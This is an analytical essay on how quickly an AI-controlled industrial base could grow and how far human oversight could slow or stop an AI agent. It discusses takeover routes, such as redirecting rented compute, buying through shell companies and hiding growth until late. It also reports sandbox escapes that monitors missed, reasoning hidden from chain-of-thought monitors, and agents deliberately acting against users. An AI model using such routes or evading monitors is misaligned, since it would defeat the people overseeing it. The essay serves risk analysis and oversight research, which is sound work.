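The tables can also hide bottlenecks, because they treat every dollar of an industry's output as interchangeable. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* worried most about advanced computer chips, which come from a complex supply chain with long waiting times. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the equipment needed, so the economy could compensate for long waits by building more capacity. But Binder had not examined the question in detail and granted that the figures for a larger industry might hide the problem. Chips' small share of the total cost is only partly reassuring, because a missing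 lithography machine can stop a chip factory however little the machine adds to the size of the economy.

Raw materials other than oil seem less likely to limit growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become several times more expensive without slowing growth much. Among metals, falling ore quality matters most for copper. Binder estimates that copper mining would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per ton in an economy ten times the present size. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

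An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), assessed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still found high confidence in explosive growth unwarranted, partly because nobody knew how strongly governments would respond or how tight the physical limits would be. Binder's tables have since narrowed the uncertainty about physical limits, but they don't cover government responses.

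### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Binder holds technology fixed. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar try to follow growth as technology improves, and they divide that growth into three stages. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the essay as a rough note.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run companies, and another doubling as people who lose office jobs move into manual work. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that this could happen within a few years.

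Tenfold is probably too high. The best companies tend to employ the best workers, so the first two factors overlap, and twice as many manual workers can't produce twice as much without more machines. Binder's own figures for US manufacturing also imply a smaller gain. Plants near the top of their industry get roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than average ones, and Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of such gaps. Even so, this stage could matter a lot for a takeover, because millions of people would get used to taking instructions from an AI while it still needed them.

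In the next stage, robots take over the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double about once a year. One of their two methods compares the value US manufacturing adds each year with the value of its physical capital. The first is about half the second, so the sector could in principle reproduce its equipment in two years, and perhaps in one if factories ran at night and AI managed them better.

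The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but that price applies only if the factories to make it already exist. When Davidson and Hadshar include the cost of new factories and of building them quickly, the estimate rises to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour then brings it back to about one year. They put less weight on this method, and rightly, since the result depends on several large corrections that happen to cancel out. Still, both methods give roughly the same result as Binder's, which uses far more detailed data. They aren't fully independent of it, because Binder helped to suggest the comparison with manufacturing.

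Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on the history of other industries, that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three, the first three doublings in the number of robots would take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each.

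The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build whatever people or AI systems design. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of such machines might double in days or weeks. This is the most speculative of their estimates because no such machine exists, and the argument relies mainly on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so things with brains can multiply that quickly, but it doesn't follow that anything multiplying that quickly can build complex infrastructure such as a power station.

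Another method is to extrapolate from the way costs fall as production grows. Before robots run out of energy on Earth, the calculated doubling time reaches a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the assumptions. The last figure is absurd, which suggests that the method is unreliable when extrapolated this far.

In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doublings. Binder comes close to that rate without nanotechnology. According to Part 4 of the technical series, a power grid made from very thin solar panels that last only one year could double in about two to four weeks, even counting the factories that make it. This limit applies only to energy. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder says they may well be the tighter constraint.

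### When robots can sustain their own numbers

A population of robots can't grow by its own efforts unless it builds new robots faster than old ones wear out. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, turn this into an exact condition. Let $r$ be the number of new robots that each working robot contributes to making in a year, through the whole chain of mines, factories and transport that robots operate. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of robots that retire each year. The population sustains itself only if

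$$\frac{r}{\delta}\,e^{ka}>1$$

$a$ is the number of robots in billions, and $k$ describes how that number affects each robot's productivity. If $k$ is zero, the condition is that $r$ exceeds $\delta$. Robots that last ten years on average retire at a rate of 0.1 a year, so each must contribute more than 0.1 new robots a year. Robots that last two years must each contribute more than 0.5 a year.

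If $k$ is positive, robots become more productive as their numbers grow, for example because they can specialise. A population too small to sustain itself might then become self-sustaining once people have built enough robots. With $r$ at 0.08, $\delta$ at 0.1 and $k$ at 0.1, that threshold is about 2.2 billion robots. If $k$ is negative, perhaps because materials run short, growth slows until the population levels off.

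An industrial explosion would require robots to far exceed the threshold. Robots that last ten years and each produce an average of 0.13 new ones a year would double their numbers only every 23 years. To double every year, each would have to produce about 0.8. The figure is now close to zero because people run the factories that make humanoid robots.

Zaccone and colleagues present the condition as a threshold, not a forecast. To consider dates, they start from a market projection of a billion humanoid robots by 2050, under which robots still don't outnumber people by 2100. To equal the human population by 2050, the robot population would have to grow at a rate of 0.55 a year for 25 years, which they treat as a deliberately extreme case. Binder estimates almost the same rate, 0.56, for a fully automated economy at present working hours. A growth rate that looks extreme for an industry run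 by people is therefore ordinary for a fully automated one, so the forecasts depend mostly on when, if ever, full automation happens.

### If physical work needs far more computing power

Binder assumes that an AI able to do office work could also operate robots without much more computing power. This might be wrong because, as the roboticist Hans Moravec observed, things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, can be much harder for computers than mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this observation to a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI can do any job given enough computing power.

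In Bara's example, replacing an hour of cognitive work takes $10^{14}$ calculations and an hour of physical work takes $10^{21}$, ten million times as many. The economy needs a billion hours of work a year, so automating all the physical work takes $10^{30}$ calculations a year. Computing power starts at $10^{22}$ a year and grows by about 22% annually. It must increase by a factor of 100 million, which takes

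$$\frac{\ln(10^{8})}{0.2}\approx 92\text{ years}$$

Cognitive work needs only a tenfold increase, which takes less than 12 years. For the next eight decades, machines do the cognitive work while people do the physical work. An AI that wanted its own industrial base would have to wait most of a century or keep people working for it.

The 92-year estimate depends heavily on the growth rate. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, which is closer to its recent pace, the wait would be $\ln(10^8)/\ln(2.5)$, or about 20 years. If the computing needed for an hour of physical work also halved every year, the wait would be about 11 years.

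The example also starts from the wrong number. Bara cites an estimate of the world's AI computing capacity as $10^{22}$ calculations per second, but the example uses the same number per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the starting point should be about $3\times10^{29}$ calculations per year, nearly a third of what the example requires. At 22% growth, capacity would then reach the required level in less than six years.

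On the other hand, a billion hours is only what about 500,000 full-time workers do in a year. A billion full-time physical workers would need 2,000 times as much computing power. With both changes, the wait is about 44 years at 22% annual growth and just under 10 years at 2.5-fold annual growth. The example shows how a gap between thinking and physical work could delay an industrial explosion, but its 92-year figure has no value as a forecast.

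Bara's figure for physical work is nearly 300 times the computing power that Binder assumes for a worker. Binder concedes that a requirement 1,000 times higher could slow growth greatly, but expects the slowdown to be temporary because the cost of running AI keeps falling. The two therefore disagree about how much computing power a skilled robot will need, which engineers can measure once such robots exist.

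Bara also considers physical tasks that machines can never do. How much these would limit growth depends on whether more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a "weak links" model in which it mostly can't. Every task is essential, and they write that "even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite." In one simple version of such a model, where cognitive and physical work count equally, if physical work stayed the same, unlimited cognitive work would only double total output.

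Binder responds that people who lose their other jobs can do the remaining tasks. If humans still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That works for a society with people to spare, but it is much less helpful to an AI trying to take over, because the people doing the last 5% of tasks could stop working.

History gives some reason to expect those last tasks to take a while. Jones and Tonetti estimate, in a measurement they call "heroic", that about 2% of the tasks not yet automated become automated each year. At that rate, half of them would remain after 34 years. AI that could learn any job would break this pattern, but AI that could learn only most jobs might not.

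### From 0.1% of industry to all of it

Suppose AI systems control 0.1% of the world's industry and can expand their part without human workers. Ten doublings would multiply that part by 1,024, to about the size of all industry today. This would take ten years if it doubled every year, or ten months if it doubled every month.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time for ten doublings |
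|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years | Binder, with delays and consumption | 22 years |
| 16.5 months | The one-product economy with a half-year delay | About 14 years |
| 1 year | Binder; Davidson and Hadshar's robot factories | 10 years |
| 4 to 8 months | Binder, with production methods redesigned for robots | About 3 to 7 years |
| 1 month | Only with technology that doesn't yet exist | 10 months |

If growth accelerated after every three doublings, as in Davidson and Hadshar's account, and the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take a little over five years.

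The starting share matters less than one might expect. An AI with 1% of industry would need between six and seven doublings, and one with 0.01% would need between thirteen and fourteen. If each doubling takes a year, starting with ten times as much saves only a little over three years.

To double an automated economy every month, an AI would need factories that other machines can build in days. Better planning or improved versions of today's factories would not be enough if construction still took months. If the one-product economy doubled monthly with a half-year construction delay, it would be 64 times larger by the time equipment begun today was ready. To sustain that growth, its equipment would have to produce about 800 times as much surplus as in the original example. If construction took a week, the factor would be 15.

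An AI might grow closer to the maximum rate than a human society would, because an agent that seeks resources as a means to some other goal does not need customers and could reinvest nearly everything it produces. Some readers of Binder's series doubted that an economy could double every year when nobody wants that many cars, but that objection would not apply to such an agent. The rows of Binder's table that leave out consumption may therefore describe an AI's industry better than a country's.

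In the input-output tables, a factory can be divided into any fraction, but nobody can build a thousandth of a chip plant, so a small industrial base has a problem that a large one doesn't. An AI with 0.1% of industry would probably lack many of the 402 industries and would have to buy from human-controlled companies, which could refuse to sell.

Part 2 of Binder's series considers an autonomous sector that starts from nothing, receives a fixed share of the economy's output every year, and reinvests everything it produces. If it receives 13% of output, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, it matches the rest of the economy in about five years. With 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The investment is 130 times smaller but the wait is little more than twice as long, because most of the growth comes from the sector reinvesting its own output. This is the more worrying result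 for anyone who hopes to prevent a takeover by limiting how much industry AI systems receive.

The rest of the world might also automate. If everyone's industry doubled every year, the AI's share would stay at 0.1%. If the AI's doubled every year and everyone else's every two years, the AI would take 20 years to catch up.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines how a leader could pull ahead if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. This requires a country or group of countries that starts with more than half of world output, so the effect would put an AI with 0.1% at a disadvantage. Forethought still considers it "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow everyone else, though less likely than for a country. A commenter on the paper argues that even a small nation could do it with a long enough head start in AI, as long as others neither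 attacked it nor cut off its trade. An AI that people recognised as a threat could hardly rely on them to refrain from either.

Steady doubling also leaves little time between when growth becomes obvious and when the AI matches today's industry. An AI that began with the equivalent of 0.1% of that industry would have 1.6% after four doublings and about 13% after seven. People who became alarmed only at 13% would have three doublings left, which would take three years if the AI doubled yearly or three months if it doubled monthly.

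All these times assume the AI has to build its own industry. If companies had already handed a quarter of the world's factories to AI systems, two doublings would be enough, and some routes to takeover would need no new industry.

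## How fast power, chips, robots and AI use have grown in practice

No economy has yet run without human workers, so Binder's doubling times are still calculations. The closest thing to a real test is the building boom behind AI, where companies have had plenty of money and a strong motive to hurry. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the leading data-centre companies' planned investment for 2026 at $715 billion, compared with slightly less than $600 billion a year for the entire US energy sector. The remaining delays are therefore mostly ones that money alone has not removed.

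### From decision to operation

The 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how long companies wait for chips, data centres and the most advanced chip factories. The table lists these estimates alongside Spencer and Singh's for grid connections, power equipment and memory factories.

| What a company wants | Usual time | What takes longest |
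|---|---|---|
| To rent existing AI chips | Hours to days | Almost nothing |
| To buy tens of thousands of AI chips | About 6 months | Delivery |
| A large data centre | 1 to 2 years | Often the power supply |
| A data centre that needs its own large power plant | 2 to 3 years | The power plant |
| A grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places | Studies of the grid and upgrades to it |
| A large transformer | 2 to 3 years | Waiting for a place in the maker's schedule |
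| A gas turbine | About 5 years | Waiting for a place in the maker's schedule |
| A memory-chip factory | About 2 years | Construction and equipment |
| A new factory for the most advanced chips | 4 to 5 years | About 3 years of construction, plus permits |

Data centres vary a lot around these figures. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the largest US sites, which Epoch AI tracks using satellite images and permits.

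Companies can often build a data centre faster than the local grid can supply it with power. New power plants also wait to be connected. The median project had spent 60 months in the queue in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), an American business association. Part of the reason is that grid operators have to study every request, including those for projects that will never be built. PV Tech's *US grid connection backlog, dominated by solar, grows to 2.6TW in 2023* reports that only 19% of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018 were running by the end of 2023. Large customers add to the requests. In Texas, they had asked for over 230 gigawatts by January 2026, mostly for data centres, while the state's record demand was 85 gigawatts. The wait has recently begun to shorten, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), which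 covers the first half of 2026.

Some companies avoid the grid by burning gas on site, but then they need turbines, which are also scarce. Spencer and Singh calculate that a site has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, because the load from AI chips swings quickly and turbines sometimes fail. The scarcity is partly a business decision. In *The IEA Weighs in*, a blog post on the IEA report, currentclimatedp notes that makers of this equipment are cautious about adding factories. Their caution is sensible, since a turbine maker that doubled its capacity for a boom would have idle factories if the boom ended.

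The bottleneck in chip production keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed the bottlenecks of 2025 as memory and advanced packaging, the step that encloses a finished chip and connects it to power, rather than the processors themselves. Memory prices then rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Spencer and Singh expect the shortage to last until at least late 2027. Helium can also be a bottleneck, because chip factories use it for cooling and have no good substitute. The 2026 war in the Middle East cut off supplies from Qatar, which had produced about a third of the world's helium. The helium example supports the worry about Binder's tables that a shortage of one cheap input can delay production in an expensive industry.

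Robots are much further behind. *World Robotics 2025* (International Federation of Robotics, 2025) reports 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and 4.66 million in use, 9% more than a year earlier. Most of these are arms that repeat a few movements in a fixed place. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production would have to double ten times to reach 13 million a year.

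Developing a humanoid robot worth mass-producing has taken longer than building a factory for it probably would. The factory would resemble a car plant, and Tesla delivered the first cars from its Shanghai plant less than a year after breaking ground in January 2019. Tesla planned to make thousands of its Optimus robots in 2025 but fell well short, and its engineers had particular trouble with the hands. A robot maker also needs motors, gears and magnets in quantities that suppliers have never had a reason to produce.

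### Why computing power outpaces electricity

Power, chips, robots and AI use have grown at very different rates. The table converts each growth rate into a doubling time. The computing and site-power figures are trends since 2024, and the others cover a single year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
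| Electrical capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Industrial robots in use | 9% | 8 years |
| World electricity demand | 3% | 23 years |

The figures for the largest site come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the growth in total electricity demand comes from the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). The chip sales figures are also from Epoch AI. Chip sales grew even faster in 2023, about sixfold.

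The largest site's computing power grew faster than its electrical capacity because chips improved. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives about 1.4, so computing power per watt rose roughly 40% a year. Spencer and Singh, also using Epoch AI's data, report that leading AI chips have improved by 30% to 40% a year on this measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Epoch AI's study of more than 500 machines over a longer period, reports that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year while their power needs doubled annually. Useful work may grow even faster than computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

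Data centres can expand much faster than the electricity system that supplies them because they are still a small part of it, not because chips have improved. They use a little over 1.5% of the world's electricity, and world demand grows by about 3% in a normal year, so they could double their consumption by using about half of one year's growth. Doubling is much harder where many data centres share a local grid.

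Owners of AI data centres can also outbid other customers for electricity. A leading AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its chips, which is five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant of the same capacity. Once an owner has paid for the chips, even very expensive electricity is worth buying. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that anyone prepared to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

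This advantage shrinks as AI grows. Ostrovsky estimates that US AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues, while all of US industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025. At that size, AI could no longer expand by taking a little power from everyone else, and its growth would depend much more on how fast people can build power plants. Solar power can grow quickly. China added 277 gigawatts of it in 2024, which raised its solar capacity by 45%. Solar panels are mass-produced and need no turbine, but they still need transformers, land and storage or another source of power at night.

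Epoch AI's essay on waiting times predicted a slowdown for a similar reason. A company that wants ten times as much computing power has to move from renting chips to buying them, then to building data centres, and eventually to paying for new chip factories. Each tenfold increase adds about a year of waiting. At the growth rate of the time, a trillion-dollar cluster would have arrived around 2030, but the essay predicted that these delays would push it back to 2035.

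The slowdown hasn't clearly begun. Epoch AI sees hints of slower growth in chip sales since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. The essay gave late 2029 or 2030 as the completion date for Meta's Hyperion data centre, one of its examples, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects completion in 2028. The essay's explanation for why growth would slow still seems right, since nobody has found a way to build an advanced chip factory in six months.

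By the same ranking, the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Its chips and other computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, built by SpaceX, could draw 946 megawatts but had more computing power. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

### The fastest builds on record

Colossus, the predecessor of Colossus 2, is the best-known fast data center build. Musk's company xAI opened it in Memphis in 2024, 122 days after starting work. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investment firm's slide deck, quotes xAI as saying that others had told it to expect 24 months, and gives 234 days as the average time to build an American house.

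Most of what Colossus needed already existed. xAI housed it in a former Electrolux factory and used chips from Nvidia, whose suppliers had spent years building the capacity to make them. To avoid waiting for the grid, xAI brought in gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in the surrounding neighbourhoods. The 122 days measure how quickly a determined company could bring these together.

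Colossus 2 suggests that the first case wasn't a fluke. In Epoch AI's site-by-site data, it went from no computing power in February 2025 to the equivalent of 280,000 Nvidia H100 chips by mid-October, and to twice that by April 2026.

The best-known precedents for converting whole industries come from the Second World War. The US government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and car companies switched their plants and workers to making engines, tanks and aircraft. American factories made about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941, 48,000 in 1942 and 96,000 in 1944, so output more than doubled in the first year and doubled again over the next two.

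New plants took longer than these totals suggest. Ford broke ground for a bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941 and finished its first aircraft there in the autumn of 1942. The plant didn't approach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944. Although Ford had an existing design from another company, engineers experienced in mass production and a government that would buy everything it made, it still had to build tools, train tens of thousands of workers and handle repeated design changes.

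Some wartime speed records leave out most of the work. In November 1942 a Californian shipyard launched a cargo ship less than five days after laying its keel, but workers had already assembled large sections of it. The Colossus figure also leaves out the time it took to make the chips and put up the building.

All these cases moved resources from one use to another. Aircraft production grew fivefold between 1941 and 1944, while total US output grew by only about half. A single project or industry can grow extremely fast by drawing on the rest of the economy, but the economy as a whole cannot grow this way. Colossus and Willow Run are therefore good guides to how fast an AI could get one large data centre or robot factory built, but they are much less useful for estimating how fast it could double all of industry. Binder estimates that this would take about a year under full automation. At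 its best, the wartime economy grew by about 19% a year, a doubling time of four years.

### How quickly people and firms have taken up AI

People have adopted AI much faster than anyone can build a power station, since they didn't need a permit or new equipment to start using it. Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, more than four doublings in about three years. Adoption can be faster among specialists. According to Epoch AI, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

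Firms have adopted AI more slowly. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The McKinsey figure is the most informative of the three, because a company can buy subscriptions for everyone without changing how it works.

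Energy companies, which an AI with industrial plans would need most, have been slow to adopt AI. The IEA finds that proven uses of AI could lower energy costs in heavy industry, but the energy sector isn't taking full advantage of AI because it lacks digital skills and usable data.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an influential argument that this slowness will last. They separate inventing an AI method from building useful products, people deciding to use them, and reorganising work around them. The early steps can be quick, but the last one takes decades. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had also redesigned their factories' layout, management and worker training, which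 took about forty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that this limits risk as well as profit. In their view, the ability to change the world matters more than intelligence, and people decide how much of that ability to hand over. A company normally lets a system make important decisions only after it has done well at minor ones. An AI that would turn the world into paperclips would probably show terrible judgement in a small job, long before anyone gave it control of a factory. The process is even slower where mistakes can kill people, because of caution and rules that deliberately slow deployment.

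*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up by Narayanan and Kapoor, answers the obvious objection that ChatGPT grew rapidly by arguing that the number of users is a poor measure of how deeply they use a product. ChatGPT had offered reasoning models for almost a year, but before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, fewer than 1% of its free users tried one on a given day. The gap between Gallup's 53% and 16% fits this answer well. The mathematics preprints fit it less well, because mathematicians changed how they do their main work within months. For purely digital jobs, an estimate of decades now looks far too long.

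Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and others behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, and that AI able to do everything people do would not be one if it came soon. They still disagree, mostly about whether such AI is near. The takeover argument is about this kind of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor exempt from their claim that AI is a normal technology.

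Even for weaker systems, slow adoption protects people only from some routes to power. OpenAI's agents could run commands on Hugging Face's servers without anyone at Hugging Face having to adopt them first. An AI that steals or rents computing power needs only a few careless or willing owners, so it doesn't have to persuade the three-quarters of American businesses that don't use AI to start. The firms that run large amounts of computing equipment are also among the keenest adopters of AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the most advanced AI systems, so an AI could gain a great deal by redirecting it. A customer with an ordinary cloud account can get hundreds of chips within days.

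The argument is stronger against a takeover that relies on factories, mines and power stations under AI control. If firms take decades to hand these over, an AI that acts next year will find few of them already under AI control. It could build new ones instead, and the electricity example partly supports this option, because much of the forty-year delay came from old factories built around steam engines. A new factory could use electric motors properly from the start. An AI's own factories would likewise have no old practices to change, though they would still have to wait for electrical transformers.

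A dangerous system might not fail in a small job first, because a patient one would do small jobs well.

### How much of the delay AI could remove

All of these times come from an economy that people run, so they include nights when building sites are empty, waits for investors who want to see a return before they pay for the next stage, and officials' year-long backlogs. Environmental reviews of large US projects took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, longer than it takes to build a chip factory. Capable AI could prepare the applications, check the designs and plan the deliveries. With good robots, it could also keep the site working all night. Epoch AI acknowledges that automation could shorten waiting times in these ways but considers any estimate very speculative.

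A long wait for equipment is also a poor guide to how long the equipment takes to make. Suppose a factory produces 50 turbines a year and has orders for 250. A new customer waits five years, even if each turbine takes one year to make. A customer who buys someone else's place in the queue might wait one year, and doubling the factory's output would halve everyone's wait. The five-year wait for real turbines therefore reflects how many factories people chose to build when demand was low. An AI with enough money could shorten its own wait considerably, as xAI did, but not for a hundred sites at once, because there wouldn't be enough places in the queue to buy.

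Other delays come more from the physical work. The machines that print the most advanced chips take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then need months more to install them and reduce the share of faulty chips. Better planning would save some of this time, but how much is unknown because nobody has tried to build a chip factory with AI that works as well as the best engineers.

Past growth could also make a takeover look faster than it would be, because data-centre companies have had help that an AI might not get. At least 37 US states offer them tax incentives, banks lend to them, and suppliers compete for their orders. Even so, local opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone, with residents raising concerns as ordinary as noise, water and electricity bills. An AI that ordered turbines through a shell company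 would wait in the same queue as other buyers, and one that people had recognised as a threat would have trouble getting any.

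## How far human oversight slows or stops an AI agent

Suppliers can refuse to sell turbines to a dangerous AI only once somebody has noticed the danger. Somebody then has to decide that it is serious, and somebody with the power to stop the AI has to act. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, points to a case at OpenAI where all three steps went well. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. Deciding and stopping therefore took about eight times as long as noticing, even though one company controlled the agent, the computers and the monitoring.

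### Noticing

People can't read everything an agent does. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in the July attack, or nearly five a minute, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Developers therefore use other AI models as monitors, which read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action or call in a person. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

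In May 2026 the institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to warn that monitorability was likely to decline. By December the institute had test results, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

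Models have needed to work through hard problems in writing, where a monitor can read along. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for models tested before it was about six minutes. Recent models can also better control what they write down when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

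Another test measured how often models escaped a simulated sandbox undetected when the monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out. An unnamed newer model succeeded in 32%, and earlier models in less than 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

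A 45% chance of going unnoticed is less alarming for a long plan than for a single act. An agent that had to get past such a monitor five times, with the same independent chance each time, would go unnoticed throughout in about 2% of attempts. With a 15% chance each time, it would do so in less than one in 10,000. Tripling the chance for one step from 15% to 45% therefore multiplies the chance for five steps by 243. The true figure for a long plan is probably above 2%, because a monitor that misses something once is likely to miss it again.

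The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, and a takeover would probably involve both. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), helps to explain why. It found that models with better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they do write. These two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but developers use pretraining and reinforcement learning to make models more capable, so Pachocki and colleagues expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models improve.

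Good monitoring matters more if agents can escape containment. AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies quickly locked down their test environments after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with the models' capabilities. Rein observes, however, that current systems still seem rather bad at concealing misbehaviour, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence. That evidence helps only when somebody looks at it, which took months in some of those cases.

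Knowing what an agent did also doesn't explain why it did it. If the cause lies in training, stopping the agent solves little, because the next model may have the same fault. METR's risk report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations into the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to have access to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

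METR's own work at OpenAI fell well short of this. METR took no payment for it, but the agreed scope left out the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. Switching a model off quickly can make it harder to learn what went wrong.

### Deciding

An organisation that isn't sure how far to trust an AI can check everything at first and relax later. Utah does this with Doctronic's AI system, which renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the early stages, and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes the later stage, when only a sample is checked. *Utah approves 1st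 AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the state began a similar pilot in October 2026 with Nolla Health, whose AI issues new prescriptions for acne.

| What doctors check | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
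| A sample | About 10%, chosen at random | A weekly sample |

Dinsmore counts the first 250 renewals separately for each class of drug, which would mean considerably more checking than 250 patients in all.

Five months into the Doctronic pilot, doctors were still checking every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually thought the request unnecessary. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The sample was small and the doctors supplied the data themselves, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement was between doctors rather than between doctors and the AI.

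Staged approval finds common faults but often misses rare ones. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake in one case in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 cases contain no such mistake and a 29% chance that the first 1,250 contain none. Once doctors check only a tenth of the cases, each mistake has a 90% chance of going unchecked, and there is about a 35% chance that ten in a row all go unchecked. This risk is tolerable in Utah because a bad renewal harms one patient and a pharmacist may still catch it, but staged approval would be a poor way to supervise an AI that could black out a region with one command.

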